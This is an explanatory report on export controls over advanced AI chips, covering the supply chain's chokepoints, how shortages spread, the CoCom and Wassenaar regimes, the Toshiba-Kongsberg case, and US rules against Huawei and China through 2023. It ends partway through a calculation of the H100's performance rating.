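# Cutting Off Access to Advanced Chips: The Missing Treaty and the Effects of Sanctions on Chip Supply

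## How advanced chips are made and how a buyer can be cut off

Semiconductor chips are pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits. The most advanced chips contain tens of billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and do the computing in AI systems, supercomputers, telephones and many weapons. Companies in a few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, make these chips, the machines that print them and the software for designing them. Their governments can keep these products from another country, or from a single company, by refusing permission to export them. A cut-off is a decision of this kind that stops or sharply limits access to chips, chipmaking equipment, materials or computing power. The United States has tightened cut-offs against China since 2018, a coalition of states has used them against Russia since 2022, and China has withheld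 materials that manufacturers elsewhere need. No treaty specifies when a state may or must cut off another.

How much a cut-off hurts depends on who else could supply what is withheld, and how soon. The steps in making an AI accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) differ widely in this respect.

### From design software to data centre

Making a chip starts with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and the software turns that description into standard circuit blocks, places the blocks, routes billions of wires between them and checks the result. Nobody could do this by hand for a chip with 50 to 200 billion transistors. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of three suppliers at over 85%: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a division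 of the German group Siemens that grew out of the American company Mentor Graphics. Chip designers depend on these suppliers even more than the market share suggests, because foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) insist on particular programs for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a design to pass Siemens's program Calibre before they will manufacture it. EDA software is therefore a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that losing one stops production downstream.

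The designers are somewhat easier to replace. The research group Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. All three companies are American, but Huawei in China also designs accelerators. Its main difficulty is getting good ones made in large numbers.

Making advanced chips begins with lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands builds every EUV machine in the world. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the company's share of all lithography at about 83%. Even on a "3 nm" chip (the number names a generation of manufacturing process and no longer measures anything in particular), EUV prints only a handful of layers. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV)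 machines print the rest, and ASML competes in DUV with Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China, according to *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*. A factory without EUV can reach 7 nm, or even 5 nm, by exposing the same layer several times, but at 7 nm this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV. Heise's *Lithography systems* notes that ASML can raise output only gradually because it relies on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. Both are German, so the German government also has some influence over this step.

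TSMC of Taiwan dominates fabrication, the months of printing, etching and depositing that turn a blank wafer into working circuits. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the foundry market, against 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. Those figures include many older, simpler chips. For processes of 5 nm and below, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates assumes a TSMC share of about 90%, within a range of 85% to 95%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026. But a customer who switches foundries must redo much of the design work, because each foundry has its own design rules, more than 25,000 of them at 3 nm.

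An accelerator can work only as fast as data reaches it, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. The ranking hardly matters to a buyer facing a cut-off, because the South Korean government has jurisdiction over both companies.

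Packaging then joins the processor and memory. Nearly all high-end accelerators use a method TSMC calls CoWoS, which places the parts side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, so packaging and memory limited how many accelerators the industry could build. By 2026 processors were scarce as well. The Decoder reports that AI took just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output that year and is projected to take 86% in 2027.

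The finished accelerators go into data centres, and their ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, which may be numerous.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that nuclear exporters jointly control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

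### Five things a state can withhold

Finished chips are the most obvious thing to cut off. The buyer stops receiving new chips immediately, but those it already owns keep working for years, and a buyer who sees the ban coming can stockpile more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that the slow drafting of US rules may give buyers such warning, and that Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. The main effect is that the buyer falls behind others. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so at that rate a buyer whose stock stood still would keep about 30% of its former share after one year and 9% after two.

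A ban on equipment takes even longer to have an effect. A chipmaker that cannot buy new machines keeps using the ones it has, and the loss shows up years later in plants it could not build and processes it could not adopt. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70% of ASML's DUV immersion machines (the most capable DUV type) in 2024, ahead of tighter Dutch rules. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. Losing access to servicing can hurt sooner, since these machines need constant maintenance. Existing restrictions forbid ASML from improving the alignment accuracy of machines in China or raising their output by more than 1%. Lifting an equipment ban does not bring quick relief either, because the newest EUV model arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

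Losing access to chip design software affects engineers quickly but the market only later. Customers mostly rent the programs for a fixed term, and Kundojjala and colleagues note that a customer who stops paying loses access entirely. The same happens if the supplier's government forbids renewal. Factories can still make chips whose designs are complete. Because an advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months to design, the gap in supply appears with the next generation. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, told design software suppliers that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. The restriction lasted only a few weeks, which was probably too short to have much effect on finished products.

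A chip plant uses up materials daily, so losing access to them can stop production that is already running. These materials include metals such as gallium and germanium, specialised gases, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating needed for lithography. Japanese companies are the leading makers of photoresist. How soon a cutoff does damage depends on how much material is in stock, and can range from days to many months.

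Remote access is the fastest form of supply to cut off. A company without accelerators can rent them in another country over a network, but the provider can close the account in an afternoon, and the company can't store up computing time in advance. Because the company imports no chips, remote access is also a way around a ban on finished chips. A US rule of January 2025 tried to restrict it for Chinese users, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule before it had much effect. The Congressional Research Service still lists third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

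### How a shortage spreads

Suppose a plant holds S days of stock of some material, where one day of stock is what it uses in a day at full rate. It then loses a fraction f of its supply. Each day it uses one day's worth and receives 1 − f, so the stock shrinks by f. The plant can therefore run at full rate for

S / f days.

A plant with 30 days of stock that loses 40% of its supply can run at full rate for 30 / 0.4 = 75 days. A total loss leaves 30 days, and a 10% loss leaves 300. In the 40% case, output drops to 60% of normal on day 76 and stays there until supply recovers. Managers who expect a long interruption can slow production early. At 80% of full rate, the same plant uses 0.2 days of stock per day, so its stock lasts 150 days.

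The formula assumes that the plant knows its loss from the start and that other buyers behave as before. These assumptions rarely hold. Suppose every buyer decides to raise its stock from 30 days to 60 over a 90-day period. Each now orders 120 days' worth of material in 90 days, a third more than it uses. A supplier that has lost no capacity can fill only three quarters of those orders, so fear alone has caused a 25% shortage. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes a similar effect in 2026, when makers of televisions and computers bought ahead and tightened capacity for older kinds of chip.

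Shortages also spread between products made in the same factories. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so every wafer memory makers move to AI leaves less for phones and laptops.

The earlier in the supply chain a cutoff occurs, the longer it takes to reach buyers. Epoch AI estimates that a processor wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. If TSMC stopped supplying wafers, accelerators would keep arriving for about ten weeks. A four-week stoppage would cause a four-week gap in deliveries about ten weeks later, perhaps after the political dispute had been settled. Company inventories lengthen the delay. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at manufacturing cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods.

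A product with many parts has a value of S/f for each part, and the smallest one sets the limit, so a part's price is a poor guide to its importance. For example, a company might make 1,000 circuit boards a week that sell for $3,000 each, and each board might need one ten-cent voltage regulator. If the company has no stock left and 400 regulators fail to arrive, it can't finish 400 boards, and a shortage of $40 worth of parts holds up $1.2 million in sales. The company would gladly pay a hundred times the usual price, but that doesn't help if the only supplier can't ship and engineers need months to test a substitute. Carmakers faced this problem in 2025, when China blocked exports of cheap chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia.

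### Treaties, controls and sanctions

Nearly all of the cut-offs above rest on national law. An export control forbids sending a listed item abroad, or to a listed user, without a licence. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export or class of exports, and officials can grant it freely, attach conditions or routinely refuse it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the best-known list of foreign users, the Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, some US controls also apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology.

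Sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a state imposes to punish another state or change its conduct. Export controls can serve as sanctions, but a government may also restrict exports of a machine because of what the machine can do, regardless of who the buyer is or how the buyer has behaved.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. In a political arrangement, governments promise to act in a certain way without taking on a legal duty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use items to control, is a political arrangement. Each member applies the lists through its own law, and a member that issues an export licence the others dislike has not broken a treaty.

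"Multilateral sanctions" can mean two things with very different legal force. Every UN member must apply sanctions that the United Nations Security Council orders under the UN Charter. If a coalition of states adopts the same measures, as one has against Russia since 2022, each state is bound only by its own law (in the European Union, by EU law), and countries outside the coalition may keep trading with the target.

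A chip treaty could take two nearly opposite forms. It could limit a state's right to deny chips, for instance by requiring it to give notice or reasons, or to keep supplying hospitals. This would benefit buyers and constrain the states that control chokepoints in the supply chain. Or it could oblige states to deny chips to certain buyers, so that no supplier could profit by selling to buyers another had cut off. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes this second kind of duty: its members may not send nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover it. Belfield proposes copying this duty in a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met international safeguards on advanced AI could import the best chips. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would be much less useful if AI progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of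 computing power.

No treaty on advanced chips in general forbids governments to cut off a buyer or requires them to do so. General trade law restricts export bans, but it has a security exception that governments read broadly. Security Council orders require governments to deny supplies only to the states they name.

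## 1949 to 1996: from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments began to coordinate export controls against the Soviet bloc in 1949, without a treaty. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. It never had more than 17, which were most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever written their understanding down. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an official summary from the early 1980s, describes a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. Members decided unanimously what to withhold, and each then applied the decision through its own export law.

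CoCom's members at first kept even the committee's existence secret. Washington disclosed it in 1953, after Congress complained that the allies were not doing their share, but CoCom never published its control lists. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, explains that several European governments could not have defended a public embargo at home, and that secrecy also gave them some protection against Soviet retaliation. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would refuse to acknowledge it and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly. Some members were therefore willing to take part only if there was no treaty.

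They had two reasons to cooperate anyway. First, each government learned what the others would refuse to sell, so it had less cause to fear that a neighbour would take the business. Second, in the early years the United States was giving them aid. US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to communist states. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

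### Secret lists and a veto

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which held dual-use items such as computers. Researchers estimated its length by comparing the national lists that some members published. By one such estimate, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 by July 1958. The Americans had wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, but the Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use and mostly got their way.

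A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government for an exception, and the government put the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so each had a veto over the others' exports. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests, 419 of them from the United States. They approved 836 and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that were refused.

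The number of refusals understates the effect of the veto, because 176 requests were still pending and companies that expected an American objection had little reason to apply. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member. Foreign businessmen suspected that it was holding up their sales to help American competitors. The United States also required foreign companies to get a US licence before re-exporting certain American goods, which some allies saw as infringing their sovereignty.

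Computers made up well over half the value of the exceptions approved in 1977, some $168 million, largely because American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many models. In reviewing a proposed sale, members considered the computer's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether a supplier outside CoCom could provide it. Politics also influenced decisions. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. The contract went to a French company, and Carter reversed the policy the following April. From 1984, the United States and Japan agreed limits on supercomputers that went beyond CoCom's.

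French companies also sold semiconductor technology to Poland, which US controls would have prevented. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the sale had probably already helped Soviet chipmaking. China was a CoCom target too, but it faced looser controls as its relations with the West improved. In 1983 the US Commerce Department eased its licensing rules for selling China computers, microcircuits and equipment for making and testing electronics (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*).

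The veto applied only to sales that a government submitted to CoCom in Paris. In 1976 the US Cyril Bath Company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then relented because France was already supplying similar machines, and sent the case to CoCom. CoCom rejected it because France had never admitted to any such sales, although French companies had exported similar presses without asking permission.

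### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach began in 1981, when a Soviet trade organisation bought four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company in which Toshiba Corporation held 50.8%. Each machine weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across, moving its cutting tool along nine axes at once. A more smoothly cut propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to find. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the controllers and software. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price of the four machines as $17.4 million, and lists four smaller five-axis machines that Toshiba Machine sold for $10.7 million in 1983.

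CoCom forbade sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that its machines had two, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for these two-axis machines. Both ministries approved the exports. As described, the goods fell below CoCom's limit, so the other members had no chance to veto the exports.

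The licensing system did not catch the sale, and accounts differ on how it was discovered. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* credits a letter to MITI from a former employee of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had arranged the sale. The ministry investigated in early 1986 but closed the inquiry after Toshiba Machine employees destroyed documents and lied. It opened another only after a Washington newspaper printed the story in March 1987. King's College London reports that the former employee had also tried to blackmail his colleagues and had contacted CoCom itself. It also gives a rival account, in which the US Defense Department noticed how quiet Soviet submarines had become.

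Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that the estimates are close to guesses. Toshiba employees who visited the Leningrad factory said they had seen a French machine cutting a propeller of the kind used on quiet submarines. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but if they were right, the Soviet Union had more than one supplier.

CoCom had no power to punish anyone. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Japanese government imposed a heavier penalty by barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Until 1987, Japan's export law let MITI restrict exports only for economic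 reasons, according to the National Academies. Japan then amended the law to allow restrictions for international security as well.

The U.S. Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which could have cost the group up to $4 billion a year in sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) describes how American electronics companies, fearing losses of their own, lobbied against the ban. The sanctions that President Reagan ordered in *Executive Order 12661* (1988) were much narrower. For three years from 28 December 1988, they barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg's trading company or either parent, and banned imports from the two subsidiaries only. Both measures allowed exceptions. Congress also provided for sanctions of two to five years in future cases. The U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* applies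 them to a foreign company that breaks another country's CoCom-based rules and so substantially strengthens Soviet-bloc forces in certain fields, including submarine warfare. Japanese officials objected that policing Japanese exports was their job, and no common agreement settled the question.

### What the successor gave up

CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended. Many allies now wanted Russia in the world economy and saw CoCom as an obstacle. The Gulf War had also exposed a gap, because CoCom had never covered exports to Iraq. Members closed the committee on 31 March 1994 but kept its controls in place while they negotiated a replacement, first among themselves and later with Russia. They reached agreement in December 1995 in the Dutch town of Wassenaar. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. The latest to join was India, in 2017.

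Accounts differ on how hard the United States fought to keep the old system. Fred Thompson, the Republican senator who chaired the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), said he had always read that the Clinton administration led the way in abolishing it. John Holum of the State Department, who had not been closely involved, replied that the United States had wanted strict controls but found its allies unwilling to accept them. Casey describes the American attitude as ambivalent. The record is clearer on the veto, which the United States proposed in various forms in 1993 and 1994 and its partners rejected every time.

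They also dropped CoCom's "no-undercut" rule, under which a member could not license a sale that another member had refused.

| | CoCom, 1950–1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states | No named state |
| Membership | At most 17 allied states | 42 states, including Russia; new members need everyone's consent |
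| Veto over another member's sale | Yes, for embargoed items | No |
| Control lists | Secret | Public |
| Legal force | None; members applied controls through national law | None; members apply controls through national law |
| Penalties for a member that breaks ranks | None | None |

The last two rows are the same for CoCom and Wassenaar, so the loss of the veto did not mean a loss of legal force. A CoCom member could defy a refusal, and CoCom had a procedure for doing so, the "national interest exception", but governments used it only about 12 times in the first 30 years. They accepted the veto because they shared an enemy and, early on, depended on American money.

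### How Wassenaar controls an item

A new control starts as a proposal from a member state. The Experts Group reviews the technical case, considering among other things whether countries outside the arrangement already make the item and whether it can be controlled effectively. The proposal then goes to the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually in December. Any member can block it by objecting. Russia, a founding member, has had that power since 1996 and kept it after invading Ukraine in 2022. If nobody objects, the item goes on the list, but each member must still write the change into its own law.

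That last step can take years or fail. In December 2013 the plenary agreed to control certain surveillance systems. The US Commerce Department did not propose its rules until May 2015, and in March 2016 the US government decided to seek a renegotiation of the control, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

Each member decides for itself whether to export a listed item, because the Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), leaves members to pursue its aims "through their national policies". Members report arms transfers twice a year and also report transfers or refusals of some dual-use items to countries outside the group. If Japan refuses to license a sensitive chipmaking machine for a buyer in such a country and reports the refusal, Germany can still license the same machine for that buyer the next day. The other members would encourage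 Germany to talk to Japan first, but they could not stop the sale. Under CoCom, Germany would have needed Japan's consent if the machine was embargoed and the buyer was in a target country.

In 1999, American officials tried to extend the reporting of refusals to all dual-use items, hoping that governments would hesitate to undercut one another if everyone knew about it. A few members blocked the change.

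### China as a market

At a Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that Wassenaar's most advanced economies regarded China as "an important market, not a threat". In his written testimony (Reinsch 2000, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*), he said the United States had approved two sales of five-axis machine tools to China in recent years, while its partners had approved more than twenty. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington that they would sell China chipmaking equipment even if the United States would not. Japan had approved the most advanced equipment for Project 909, a Chinese chip venture, before the US government finished debating whether to let American companies apply for a licence.

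Reinsch was defending a policy that Thompson thought too lax, so he had a motive to say that the allies would sell anyway. The licence counts support his claim, though, as does Thompson's own complaint that the allies disagreed with Washington about China. Reinsch's other argument against reviving the veto was that the United States sells arms to partners in Asia and the Middle East and probably would not want Russia to be able to block those sales.

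Senator Joseph Lieberman asked what sanctions a member faced for exporting a listed item in violation of the agreement. Holum answered that there were none, because each country made its own decisions. He thought the arrangement made it easier to persuade other governments to stop particular shipments, but said the greatest successes on dual-use goods had come from bilateral talks.

China has never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a South China Morning Post report from 2026, quotes an unnamed diplomat in Vienna as saying that China had "never actually applied". That is thin evidence, but it is consistent with what else is known. China held five rounds of talks with the arrangement, the last in 2008. In 2004 it had applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, which did not admit it. A 2015 study by the charity Saferworld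 found a feeling among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the missile group admitted it.

China's foreign ministry criticises Wassenaar and the other regimes for not being inclusive and transparent enough. In 2022 it accused "certain countries" of trying to turn them into a new CoCom, an idea some American policymakers have raised. It also says Wassenaar should keep its founding promise not to target any state or impede genuine civilian trade.

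China nevertheless borrows from the Wassenaar lists, which are public, including for some of its export controls on drones. Membership would let China vote on future changes to the lists and block them, but it would not oblige any other member to sell it a chip or a machine.

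## 2018 to 2024: US controls from Huawei to AI chips

In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year denial order against ZTE, a large Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, which barred it from receiving anything covered by US export rules. ZTE had pleaded guilty the year before to shipping American goods to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and had agreed to penalties of about $1.2 billion. BIS activated the order after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved. ZTE bought many of its most important chips from American companies such as Qualcomm, and within four weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump asked the Commerce Department to find a way for ZTE to resume business. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors, and BIS lifted the order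 in July.

The order worked quickly because ZTE depended on finished American chips. Huawei, a much larger Chinese maker of similar equipment, designed many of its own chips.

### Huawei and the limits of the Entity List

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, according to JD Supra's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule* (2020). A listing requires "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

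After the listing, American companies needed a licence to sell Huawei anything covered by US export rules, except for some dealings that BIS allowed until August 2020. But Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processors for its phones and network equipment, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. US rules covered a chip from Taiwan only in certain cases. The main test was the de minimis rule, under which the controls apply to a foreign product sent to most destinations, including China, if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) mentions this threshold when describing the options for tightening the rules on Huawei.

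The de minimis rule counts only what is inside the product. Suppose a HiSilicon processor sells for $80 and contains $4 of controlled American content. That share is 5%, far below the 25%, or $20, that would bring the chip under US rules, and it would also fall below a 10% limit. TSMC may have etched the chip on an American machine costing millions of dollars, but the machine doesn't count because it is not part of the chip. TSMC could therefore lawfully keep supplying Huawei for a year after the listing.

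### One chip and the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule applies to products based on how they were made. It had existed for decades but had mainly covered foreign products of US technology controlled for national security reasons. In May 2020 BIS extended it to Huawei by adding a footnote to Huawei's entries on the Entity List.

If TSMC were deciding in October 2020 whether it could ship the same $80 processor, the chip would fail the de minimis test, so TSMC's lawyers would look at how it was made. US rules can apply if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology. They can also apply if the plant that makes the chip, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of such technology. The second route is decisive for a foundry. WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again*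 (2020) explains that a major component is any equipment essential to making the chip to the customer's design. One essential etching machine based on listed American technology is enough, regardless of where the machine was assembled or how little the chip is worth.

The lawyers next consider the customer. The rule applies if TSMC knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is a party to the sale or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. HiSilicon placed this order, so TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese buyer, even though the chip never enters the United States. If a company with no link to Huawei had ordered an identical chip from the same production line, TSMC would not have needed a licence under this version of the rule.

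The first version of the rule, from May 2020, covered Huawei's own designs and chips that foreign factories made from them (Fraser-Reid, 2020), but Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in August with a rule summarised in its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*. BIS also added more Huawei affiliates to the list and replaced the temporary licence with a narrower one. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and ended shipments in September.

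The foreign direct product rule gives the US government something like its old CoCom veto, but lets it block a foreign company's sales without asking that company's government. This power lasts only as long as foundries need American equipment.

The rule still allowed some sales. BIS promised case-by-case review for chips that supported only 4G or older networks, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the foundry SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. That figure is the value of the licenses, so actual shipments may have been much smaller. Huawei also sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which soon released phones with Qualcomm chips.

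Huawei later deceived TSMC about who its customer was, using other design companies as fronts to have its Ascend AI chips made there. In the earlier Toshiba Machine case, the company got past CoCom by misdescribing the goods rather than the buyer.

### October 2022: a rule for a whole country

At the end of August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best accelerators to China without a licence. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security published controls that applied to every buyer in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the purpose as limiting China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance. It lists the uses that worried officials, including faster military planning, autonomous weapons, electronic warfare and hypersonic missile design.

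It also gives an example from before the AI boom. China's National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors and circuit boards, and BIS believed China used the machines in nuclear weapons work. BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2015, but by 2022 it considered lists of names inadequate, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and defence research, made it hard for exporters to know where a chip would end up.

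A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it met two thresholds. First, its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation had to be at least 4,800. A chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches exactly that. Second, it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters because training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators working together, and a slow connection makes each of them less useful.

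Two new versions of the foreign direct product rule extended these controls to chips made abroad. One covered foreign chips above the limits that were bound for China and made with listed American technology. The other covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as machines that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second within about 1,180 cubic metres. BIS also applied a broad version of the rule, similar to the one it used for Huawei, to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

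The rest of the rule aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. Exporters needed a licence to supply any item covered by US rules, however ordinary, if they knew it would help make chips at a Chinese plant producing one of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors (the raised kind that advanced chips use);
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers;
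- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less.

Exporters needed a licence to supply a plant in China with chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology, even if they did not know what the plant made. The rule also covered parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines, since a ban on finished machines would achieve less if China could import the components. The US reviewed licence applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the US or certain allied countries.

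BIS restricted people as well as goods. A "US person", which includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, now needed a licence to help one of these plants make chips, even with products that US rules did not otherwise cover. An American engineer could not service a Japanese machine at an advanced Chinese chip plant without a licence, even if the machine contained nothing American. A commenter on the rule warned that China might pay such engineers to give up their citizenship. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and that immigration was outside its powers.

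BIS described the new chip control as unilateral in its rule, and said that if an export control regime adopted a control on the same items, it would apply that control instead. This was unlikely to happen soon because Russia can block new listings in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own equipment controls in 2023 after talks with Washington.

Most of the rule took effect within two weeks, before the public could comment. BIS later explained that, with six months' notice, Chinese companies could have bought key machines and stockpiled parts. It expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, nearly all of them for chips and computers.

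### October 2023: measuring the chip

Within about a month of the 2022 limits' publication, Nvidia had an accelerator for China that fell outside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original rule had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new rule dropped the limit on connection speed and relied on two measures of the chip itself.

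The first is total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which the industry counts as two operations. The formula is therefore

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Data sheets normally include the factor of 2 already, so a reader can multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

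The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / die area,

where the die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors.

BIS combined the two measures into two levels of control for data-centre chips.

| Level | A chip falls in this level if | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
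| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Lower | TPP is from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to demand a licence |

BIS added density so that buyers could not replace one forbidden chip with several small ones. If a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 mm² into four equal chips, each has a TPP of 4,000, which is below 4,800. But each still has a density of 20, so it stays in the upper level. The designer would have to divide the original chip into more than ten pieces to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and then connect them. The designer could instead lower the density, but that takes more silicon for the same computing power, which is expensive.

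Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, is far above the limits. Its data sheet advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. The rule excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion. The calculation is then

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

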